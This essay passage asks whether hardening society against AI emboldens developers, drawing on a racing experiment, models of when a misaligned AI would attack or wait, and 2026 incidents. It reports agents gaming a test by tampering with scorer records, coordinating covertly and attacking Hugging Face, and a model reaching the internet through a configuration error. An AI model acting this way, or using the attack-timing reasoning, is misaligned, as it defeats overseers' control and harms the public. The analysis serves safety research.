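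Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30 percent chance in the 60 percent group and a 45 percent chance in the 90 percent group.

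Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main expectations. The first was that people facing a maximum risk of 90 percent would choose Safe more often than people facing 60 percent, and the second was that a participant's general willingness to gamble would predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

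The payoffs may partly explain why the higher risk made no difference. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe earns 5.4 units by always choosing Safe. Always choosing Unsafe as well leads to a tie and earns an average of 27.2 units when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 6.8 when it is 90 percent, which is still slightly more than always choosing Safe earns. A player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival could earn 16.6, because they would narrowly lose the race and so face no setback. The researchers' model favors that strategy at 90 percent, but the participants did not play more safely on average.

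The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after the first results did not match their predictions. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in the regressions, which accounted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. One figure's caption reverses the difference, but the averages and the rest of the analysis show more Unsafe choices when the risk was lowest.

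Taken at face value, these averages suggest that participants compensated very little. Lowering the maximum risk from 60 to 10 percent makes each Unsafe choice one-sixth as dangerous, so participants would have had to make six times as many to cancel the protection, but they made about 15 percent more. For a winner who behaved like the average participant, the chance of a setback would fall from 33 to 6 percent, and the extra Unsafe choices would cancel only about 3 percent of the reduction.

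However, the experiment did not test hardening. It varied the winner's private risk, not the damage from a shared catastrophe. The winner's choices could not hurt the loser or anyone outside the race, whereas a rival's AI accident could hurt everyone. Participants already chose Unsafe more than half of the time at the highest risk, and they had at most a few pounds at stake. A developer that is now holding back because it fears a disaster might react more strongly than they did.

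Other findings came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned only after seeing that their main predictions had failed. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round, which more than doubled the odds in one of the regressions. Those who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

The evidence that people were reacting to their rivals is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the preregistered analysis, which allowed some pairs to be riskier than others throughout the race, the link with the rival's last choice was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating the link as causal. They recommend policies that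 reduce competitive pressure, but every participant raced against one rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take under less pressure.

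## A misaligned AI system in place of an enemy state

A misaligned AI system might cause harm because the harm serves its goal, which would make it more like the enemy state of nuclear strategy than like a system that fails by mistake. But much of what made a nuclear enemy deterrable could be missing. McNamara could threaten Soviet cities and factories, while an AI system may have no territory or population to lose. Its developer might not know it was misaligned until it acted. The system also might not value its survival the way a government does, because it could lose many copies of itself and still reach its goal through the rest.

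Hardening could stop a misaligned AI system in two ways. If the system compares the likely results of its actions, it may leave a well-defended target alone, which is deterrence by denial. If it doesn't, it may try to get in and fail. The system doesn't have to be conscious in either case. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses the word "goals" to mean only that a system's actions tend to bring about certain outcomes.

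### When an attack is worth attempting

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds. G is what success is worth to the system, B is what it gets if the attack fails, and W is what it gets from not attacking. On average, attacking is worth pG + (1 − p)B, so the system attacks if

p > (W − B) / (G − B)

If G is 100, B is 0 and W is 20, the cutoff is a 20 percent chance of success. Hardening that lowers the chance from 30 to 10 percent therefore prevents the attack. Lowering it from 30 to 25 percent leaves the attack worth attempting, though it would fail more often.

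Tan's inequality for a nuclear first strike uses the same comparison but solves for the size of the prize instead of the chance of success. The main difference between the nuclear and AI cases is in B, the payoff from a failed attack, which deterrence by punishment lowers by threatening retaliation. In the AI example, lowering B from 0 to −300 would raise the chance of success needed to justify an attack from 20 to 80 percent, but it is hard to think of a threat that severe against an AI system, which has no cities to retaliate against.

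The cutoff also depends on W. If the developer has a 90 percent chance of replacing the system whatever the system does, W falls from 20 to 2, and so does the cutoff. If replacement is certain, W is zero and any chance of success is enough to make an attack worthwhile. Hardening no longer deters a system in that position, but if it holds the attack's chance of success to 10 percent, the attack still fails nine times in ten.

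Denial deters only a system that recognizes the defenses. A system that puts its chances of success at 30 percent when they are really 10 percent will attack and usually fail. This conflicts with Trammell's advice to prefer safety measures that people don't notice. Developers have less reason to take extra risks when defenses are hidden, but a misaligned system also has less reason to hold back. Secrecy may be the better choice if a failed attack would do little harm, but if even a failed attack could kill many people, deterring it with visible defenses may be worth some extra risk-taking by developers.

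An AI system that doesn't weigh consequences might keep attacking after it fails. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, two attempts give the system a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If hardening lowers the chance per attempt to 10 percent, the system needs seven attempts to reach 52 percent. Those five extra attempts give the defenders five more chances to notice the attack and switch the system off, but hardening achieves little if nobody is monitoring the system.

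### Why threats add little

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model the conflict as a game in which people and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack the other. "Attack" has a broad meaning. For people, it includes shutting the system down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, it means anything that might permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters:

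| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

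Salib and Goldstein conclude that legal penalties would not deter a misaligned AI. Its owner already has good reason to replace it with a version that does more of what the owner wants, so a threat of shutdown does not worsen the outcome the system already expects. In the decision rule, W is already as low as B.

The model assumes that attacking is more effective than defending, and hardening could make that less true. If hardening cut the AI's gain from attacking unprepared people from 5,000 to 2,500, the AI would do better by leaving them alone, as long as they left it alone too. But people in the model would still rather shut it down, because that gives them 5,000 instead of 3,000. The AI would then fight, because fighting gives it 1,000 and giving in gives it nothing. Hardening alone would keep the peace only if it made fighting no better for the AI than being shut down.

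The alternative is to make peace worth more to the AI. Salib and Goldstein first consider a legal right not to be deleted. People would still exploit the system for their own purposes, but it would get 1,500 from obeying and 1,000 from fighting, so it would obey. They think this arrangement would be fragile, partly because people couldn't credibly promise to honor the right as AI became more capable. A small change in the payoffs, such as raising the value of fighting to 1,600, could also lead the system to fight. Hardening could help by keeping the gains from fighting low.

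Salib and Goldstein prefer to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But many small trades could make continued peace more valuable than victory. If trade raised W to 60 in the decision rule, the cutoff would rise to 60 percent, and there would be much less need for hardening. This approach depends on people having something the AI wants, and on both sides expecting the trade to continue.

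The game also allows a version of the emboldening argument in which hardening both protects people and emboldens them. If hardening makes people less afraid of how a system might respond, they may be more willing to shut it down. That is usually desirable with a misaligned system, but the system might anticipate it. For example, a system with a 15 percent chance of success doesn't attack when W is 20. Hardening lowers its chance to 10 percent, but also makes its operators so willing to replace it that W falls to 5. The cutoff is now 5 percent, so the system attacks. Hardening that reduced its chance below 5 percent would have prevented the attack.

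Hardening probably does little today to make AI companies more willing to retire their systems, because they already do so freely. Salib and Goldstein point out that software companies routinely retire old versions of their products, and AI companies do the same with little sign that fear of the systems holds them back.

### Acting early or waiting

A rival that saw a missile defense under construction might have been tempted to attack before it was finished. A misaligned system could have the same reason to hurry. But suppose its chance of success is 25 percent now and will be 60 percent next year, when people have given it more access, with a 20 percent chance that its developer replaces it before then. It would wait, because waiting gives it a 48 percent chance of success overall.

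A government then announces defenses that will reduce next year's chance of success to 10 percent. Attacking next year is no longer worthwhile. With the same payoffs as before, attacking now is worth 25 and never attacking is worth 20, so the system attacks at once. The announcement brings the attack forward but lowers the chance of a successful attack from 48 to 25 percent. If the present chance were only 15 percent, the announcement would not provoke an attack. This is a reason to secure whatever a system could exploit today before publicizing plans for next year.

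In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) consider attacks by AI systems no more capable than humanity as a whole. They note the argument that a misaligned system would wait until it was likely to win, but they still find early attacks plausible. Their reasons are that a system that expects deletion has little to lose, and that a system might overrate its chances or have a goal that doesn't require taking over the world. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that a model due for replacement within months might have to act as soon as it had any chance.

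In the example above, the system would stop waiting once the risk of replacement passed 58 percent. AI companies replace their models often, which seems to favor Ord's view. But replacement matters less to a system if its successor will probably pursue the same goal. A misaligned system that expected to pass its goal on could wait with less risk to that goal, and its developer might get no warning from a failed attack.

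### Defenses against a far more capable system

These calculations assume that hardening lowers the chance of a successful attack. It is disputed whether hardening could do so against an AI far more capable than people. In April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its worst ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and uses drones against the survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in response that July that people could make such an easy victory unlikely. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted and answered Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

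Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary new abilities while everyone else's defenses barely improve. It expects cures for cancer and aging by 2029, so he thinks medicine and public health should have advanced too. He estimates that better ventilation and air filters could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that modestly stronger immune defenses could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Multiplying the estimates assumes that the measures don't overlap and that most people have them.

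He makes similar arguments about computer security and persuasion. An AI that finds flaws in software helps attackers at first, but programmers could eventually use the same kind of AI to remove the flaws before releasing their code. People could also use their own AI systems to check what a more persuasive AI tells them.

Buterin does not expect these defenses to work perfectly, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. Under the decision rule, if W is 80 because the AI already has most of what it wants, the cutoff is 80 percent, and defenses that lower its chance of success from 95 to 70 percent would deter it. The same defenses would not deter an AI that expected to be switched off the next day.

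Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that slower AI progress than in the scenario would leave more time to prepare. He objects that the AI systems themselves would build the defenses. By 2028 in the scenario, a few companies control nearly all advanced AI, and their systems are misaligned. Those systems could produce impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. The powerful position that gives an AI a reason not to attack would therefore also give it influence over the defenses.

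Other readers debated whether people would notice if an AI deliberately left out good defenses. Tom Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of the best defenses and comparing it with the AI's. If the AI had missed a very good idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that a company's employees would agree on what an omission meant. As a comparison, he said that OpenAI could adopt many reforms to limit its own power but doesn't, and that most people don't conclude from this that it has bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden thought that pressure from a whole company would make a real difference. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but expected the company's leaders to trust their AI.

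They also disagreed about whether a second, well-behaved AI could help. Kokotajlo feared that an AI six months behind the leader would be too late. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, because building factories and other infrastructure takes years. Finnveden worried that several misaligned systems might cooperate against people. Davidson replied that any one of them could inform on the others in return for a deal with humans, though another reader doubted that people could enforce a deal with a superhuman AI.

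Kokotajlo's objection is most convincing for defenses that only the most advanced AI could design. People already understand air filters and germ-killing lamps and could install them before a system like Consensus-1 existed. Sabotaging them later would be harder to hide than failing to invent something. But these preparations might not be enough in a long conflict, because a country with a secure power grid could survive an AI's first strike and still lose to the robot army that Kokotajlo imagines would follow.

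Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, pointed out that people rarely build defenses before they need them, and that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead to large investments in protection against the next disaster. Hardening could still work, but anyone proposing filters in most buildings has to explain who will pay for them before anything goes wrong.

### Several layers, several routes

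Barten and Martin recommend layers of imperfect defenses, so that one stops what another misses. Three independent layers that each stop 70 percent of attempts would let only 2.7 percent through. But they warn that success in a single area, such as gaining control of a weapon of mass destruction, might be enough for an AI to take over. If a second route has only one such layer, a system that tries both routes has a 32 percent chance of success. Adding a fourth such layer to the first route would lower that chance only to 31 percent.

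People can also serve as layers of defense. Suppose a dangerous action requires three officials to agree, and an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, it has a 0.8 percent chance of persuading all three. But their decisions may not be independent, since a forged order from a superior might convince all three at once.

Barten and Martin expect the law to put defenders at a further disadvantage, because a defensive AI would have to obey it while an attacking AI could steal computing power and manipulate people freely. But the defender could have the public's trust and the help of the authorities. They leave open which side would have the advantage, and warn that the danger could remain even if researchers learned how to align AI. If one company aligns its own AI, that does not stop somebody else's from attacking. This is a good reason to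 attempt hardening despite the difficulty, since a secure water supply is harder to attack no matter who built the AI.

### Control without an attack

A misaligned system may not need to attack anything. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as its author's personal view, argues that people will give AI control of important systems because doing so is useful. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AI. One has a team examine every trade the AI recommends, and the other follows the recommendations blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade much faster.

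Reversing the decision then does harm. If a hospital starts using AI and saves 200 patients a week instead of 100, turning the AI off means 100 more patients die each week. Each improvement increases the harm of going back, while experts disagree about whether the newest system is dangerous.

In the decision rule, this moves W close to G. If an AI can get 95 out of a possible 100 without attacking, it will attack only if it is more than 95 percent sure of success. Hardening could easily deter such an AI, but people would still have lost control. Buterin's argument that a powerful AI would be cautious is therefore only partly reassuring.

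MIRI's evidence that people wouldn't turn such systems off is weaker than its account of why they would adopt them. MIRI cites the death of Thomas Edison in 1931, when the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honor. Critics objected that this would be expensive and might kill people, and people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. MIRI acknowledges that a threat to humanity would be a stronger motive than a tribute, but argues that people would first have to agree that the threat was real, which could be difficult when a shutdown would certainly kill some of them.

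Backup systems that work without AI would make shutdown easier. If the hospital kept enough trained staff and equipment to save 180 patients a week without the AI, turning it off would lead to 20 more deaths a week instead of 100. The competition in the essay's investment example would also discourage hospitals from paying for staff they seldom needed, so governments might have to require these backups. This kind of hardening preserves people's ability to change their minds about using the AI, though it does nothing to block an attack.

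### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

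OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at the company and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. The agents then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept their cheating, including by tampering with records of what they had done. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face.

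The agents acted without authorization and caused harm, but they were trying to get a better test score. In an online discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, one reader pointed to a section reporting that the agents rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by people. A system making a calculated bid for power would have had strong reason to avoid it.

The discussion also suggests that some agents had little to lose. One reader, citing the report, said that agents could not break into about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs in the intended way. Agents also believed that the scorer would reject an answer they had seen by an improper route, and they called an agent that had seen one "poisoned". Other agents recruited the poisoned ones, and those that had nearly used up their computing budgets, for the shared effort, arguing that hundreds of others could benefit. An agent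 that expects a score of zero resembles the system in the decision rule whose W has fallen to B. Punishing such an agent would not have deterred it. Still, the test had told the agents to hack, so their behavior is uncertain evidence of what they would do in ordinary work.

Separating the agents failed to prevent them from cooperating. Some of the restraint came from the agents themselves. One recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another, which had already taken part in the attack, vetoed a plan to deceive people. Such refusals depend on how a developer trains its systems, so they are not evidence that hardening worked. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its researchers from using it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company also promised tighter safeguards in its account of the incident.

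OpenAI could switch the model off because it still controlled the computers that ran it. In Salib and Goldstein's terms, the model was a low-power system, meaning that people can reliably control it even when its goals conflict with theirs. No hospital or bank depended on the model, so turning it off was much less disruptive than the shutdowns in MIRI's essay would be.

The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI restricted it to one week of activity, and the researchers could not run the main model themselves. They had too little time to read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the AI they used for analysis failed to make clear that another agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. OpenAI could also remove material from the report, though METR states that the company removed nothing important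 to the report's conclusions except where the report says so.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. More capable systems might recognize more reliably which attacks would fail, and wait instead of trying them. Defenders would then have fewer failed attempts to learn from, and a year without attacks would be weak evidence that their defenses were working.

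## What AI developers have done as dangers and safeguards changed

In 2026, AI companies delayed, restricted and resumed work on their most capable systems. Those decisions can be checked for signs of emboldening, meaning that a developer trained or released a system sooner, or in a more dangerous form, because the outside world was better protected. For example, suppose the firms that make DNA to order begin checking every order for dangerous sequences, and an AI company then releases a biology model it had been holding back. This would count as emboldening if the company's records showed that it released the model because of the checks.

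A company might instead release the same model because it had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training would change the model but leave the outside world as vulnerable as before, so the release would not be evidence about the effect of hardening.

### The rule that safeguards permit release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out which safeguards a model needs before the company deploys it. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful persuasion and AI that improves itself, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under a rule like this, better protection leads to earlier release by design, even if nobody becomes careless. The important question is whether total risk stays below its earlier level.

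Whether hardening makes the public safer depends on how the developer writes its release rule. Suppose a model would cause expected harm of 100 if released with no protection, and its developer releases models once expected harm falls to 10. Safeguards on the model must then prevent 90 percent of the harm. If hardening cuts the harm without safeguards to 50, safeguards that prevent 80 percent are enough to bring it down to 10. The public gets the model sooner but is no safer than without the hardening. If the developer still requires safeguards that prevent 90 percent, expected harm falls to 5 and the public keeps the whole benefit of the hardening.

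Both versions of the rule apply to one model at a time. Five models with an expected harm of 10 each have a total expected harm of 50 if the harms add up. A developer can therefore follow its policy while the total risk grows.

### Astra at the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

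A model earns that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra broke out of a secure web browser and ran commands on the computer running it after the browser opened a single file.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it could release Astra, and its reasons all concern the model or the company's control over it. In tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack with normal safeguards off. Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. Automated monitors check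 Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI does not argue that banks, hospitals or software makers had become harder to attack, so nothing in its account suggests that stronger defenses elsewhere emboldened it to release the model.

Whether the release kept total risk down is harder to judge. Sol let through 41 percent of the test requests and Astra 8.5 percent. If people made the same requests of both models, Astra would do less harm overall as long as each successful request did less than 4.8 times as much damage as one on Sol. OpenAI doesn't estimate that damage, though it describes Astra as significantly better than Sol at finding flaws and building attacks. Attackers can also retry, and if attempts were independent, eight of them would give a 51 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Other safeguards, such as stricter limits on suspicious accounts,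 would lower that chance. Even a favorable comparison with Sol leaves out the option of not releasing Astra, which would have prevented its misuse.

The safeguards can also hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that they might mistake legitimate work for misuse, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this could interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An engineer trying to find flaws in a hospital's software makes many of the same requests as an attacker, so strict safeguards on a model can slow efforts to secure other systems. OpenAI responded by offering the advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

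### A head start for defenders

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had restricted access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that defenders could prepare. This kind of restriction connects hardening to release more directly than Astra's safeguards do, because if a company holds a model back until defenders have repaired their software, faster repairs lead to an earlier wide release.

That would meet the definition of emboldening and could still be a good decision. How close the nearest rival developer is can matter as much as the state of the defenses. If defenders with early access repair 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month, just over half are left after four months. If attackers would by then have an equally capable model from another source, the head start has nearly halved the number of flaws they can exploit, and a wider release adds little danger. If no other developer is close,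 the same release exposes the remaining flaws to attackers who would otherwise have had to wait.

OpenAI has used resilience as a reason to widen access. In its August statement on Astra, it wrote that advanced models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI opposes both unrestricted release and limiting such models to a few selected organizations. It argues that national resilience depends on many defenders, including government agencies. A small water company without access, for example, can't use the model to repair its systems. But each new user could misuse the model or lose control of an account, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in having more customers. The case for wider access is strongest for organizations that run important systems and have staff who can act on what the model finds.

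### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI slowed its training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives three reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in the company's internal research. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place. The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

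The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull that month to a caution flag in motor racing, which makes every driver slow down and forbids overtaking. He acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. In late September the company also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's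 latest AI model*. Releases had resumed by late November, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

In 2024 Trammell saw little restraint that safety work could undo, but by late 2026 there was some. OpenAI slowed down when the danger looked greater and sped up again when it believed its safeguards were better. If the argument is right, developers would respond to hardening in the same way, but the safeguards in these cases were OpenAI's own.

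Hardening might also prevent some of the incidents that lead companies to pause. If Hugging Face had been harder to break into, the July attack might have failed, and OpenAI might have felt less pressure to stop. However, the September pause followed an incident the company had contained, which suggests a near miss can be enough to prompt a pause. Defenders can help by reporting the attacks they block, so that a developer learns what its system did even when nothing was damaged.

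The September pause led to some security improvements. To test its new defenses, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and during this work it found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying error in February without realizing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

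Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A developer that resumes training because it trusts its own fixes may have less protection than it thinks.

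### Rivals and shared limits

Developers also speed up or slow down because of competition. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 tied pausing to the company's lead over its competitors. Under such a condition, a developer without a lead has no commitment to pause, even if hospitals and power grids are badly protected. Hardening these systems can affect a decision to pause only if the developer is far enough ahead to consider pausing.

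In September, Amodei called to "pace the frontier", a phrase already familiar in August. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies, along with limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

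Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. He adds, in the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

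Anthropic was meanwhile moving well over 100 employees into security, alignment and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it had also delayed the general release of some models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Here again, release depended on the company's own safeguards. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones.

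On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Requirements agreed in advance would make it harder for a company to lower its standards later on the grounds that society seemed better protected.

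OpenAI's proposal would also limit how far AI may surpass people, with the limit rising as safety techniques improve "and as human capabilities grow". The last condition comes close to linking AI development to the strength of the outside world, because developers could build more capable systems if people became better at checking and correcting AI's work. As with the release rule, the public would be safer only if the limit rose more slowly than people's ability to cope.

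In September, Anthropic and other leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Scripps News describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves, and notes that Amodei's November proposals go further. A voluntary accord can make caution more common, but a company that doubts its rivals will keep their word still has a reason to hurry. Evaluators inside each company could ease that doubt, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested.

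Not everyone accepts safety as the main explanation for this restraint. In September, the journalist Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A company that wanted to spend less could find it convenient to call that caution. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate". In his view, a six-week delay is a small correction to a race that Anthropic helps to sustain.

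Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz adds that liability is not enough on its own. Keeping liability would preserve one reason for companies to be cautious, though hardening could weaken that reason.

### Resilience as a reason not to restrict AI

Another worry about hardening is that governments will treat resilience as a reason to leave AI development unrestricted, much as critics charged that fallout shelters made nuclear war acceptable. This could happen even if no developer felt safer, because legislators would only need to believe that society can cope.

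The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the case for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the main techniques are well known and other developers can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for longer, governments would have to license models and restrict those that anyone can download, and they would probably need tighter controls as AI improved. These restrictions would fall on companies and ordinary users as well as on the people who cause harm, whereas resilience places no burden on AI companies.

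Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. They concede that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The comparison with Astra is also incomplete, because older tools find flaws for a person to exploit, while OpenAI believes Astra can find flaws and develop attacks without a person guiding each step. A large software company might use such a model to defend itself, but many schools and hospitals have nobody to run it, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge.

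They wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. By their account, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. They object that he never specifies where the limits would end. Unexpected abilities also make hardening difficult, since it is hard to prepare for a danger that no one has identified. General measures such as backup power and trained emergency staff would help with more kinds of surprise than a defense against one known type of attack.

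Another difficulty is that Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They consider the US government bad at all three. Restricting a handful of companies is easier because a president can often act alone. If officials cite resilience as a reason not to restrict AI and then don't fund it, the public gets neither form of protection.

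Restrictions can also create a false sense of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat a policy of limiting access, and that the damage would be greater if society had not prepared for it. This resembles the emboldening argument, except that the false confidence comes from restrictions instead of defenses. A government that trusts its restrictions may see less need to protect its power grid.

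Hardening and restraint can go together, and the disagreement is partly about how much restraint to use. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to use Mythos Preview for defense, important but insufficient by itself. Amodei wants to slow AI development while also using AI to defend against systems that others build carelessly or misuse. In the earlier example, a four-month delay helps only if someone uses it to repair the software, and without the delay attackers would get the model before much could be repaired.

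Amodei would let regulators stop the training or release of any model that fails safety requirements. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, are wary of restrictions based on harms that have not yet occurred, especially where less restrictive measures are available. They also object to governments bypassing normal democratic procedures, but a law passed by a legislature would avoid that problem.

### Separating hardening from everything else

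None of these decisions shows the effect of hardening alone, because capabilities, competition and incidents were changing at the same time. For example, one issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter reported both OpenAI's new releases in November and a national policy for screening orders of DNA and other genetic material. But OpenAI had also strengthened its own safeguards after the September pause, and Google had a new model, Gemini Neon. Either could explain the timing of OpenAI's releases, so the overlap with the screening policy doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to better biological defenses.

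Comparing one company's limits on biology with its limits on hacking would be more informative, because screening genetic material protects against biological attacks but not cyberattacks. If a developer relaxed its limits on biology but not on hacking after the screening policy took effect, general competition would be a poor explanation, since it should push the company to relax both. Faster progress in biology safeguards could produce the same pattern, so researchers would also need to know why the company made the change. Embedded evaluators with an employee's access might be able to find out, if they could see whether anyone cited the screening policy when the company decided.

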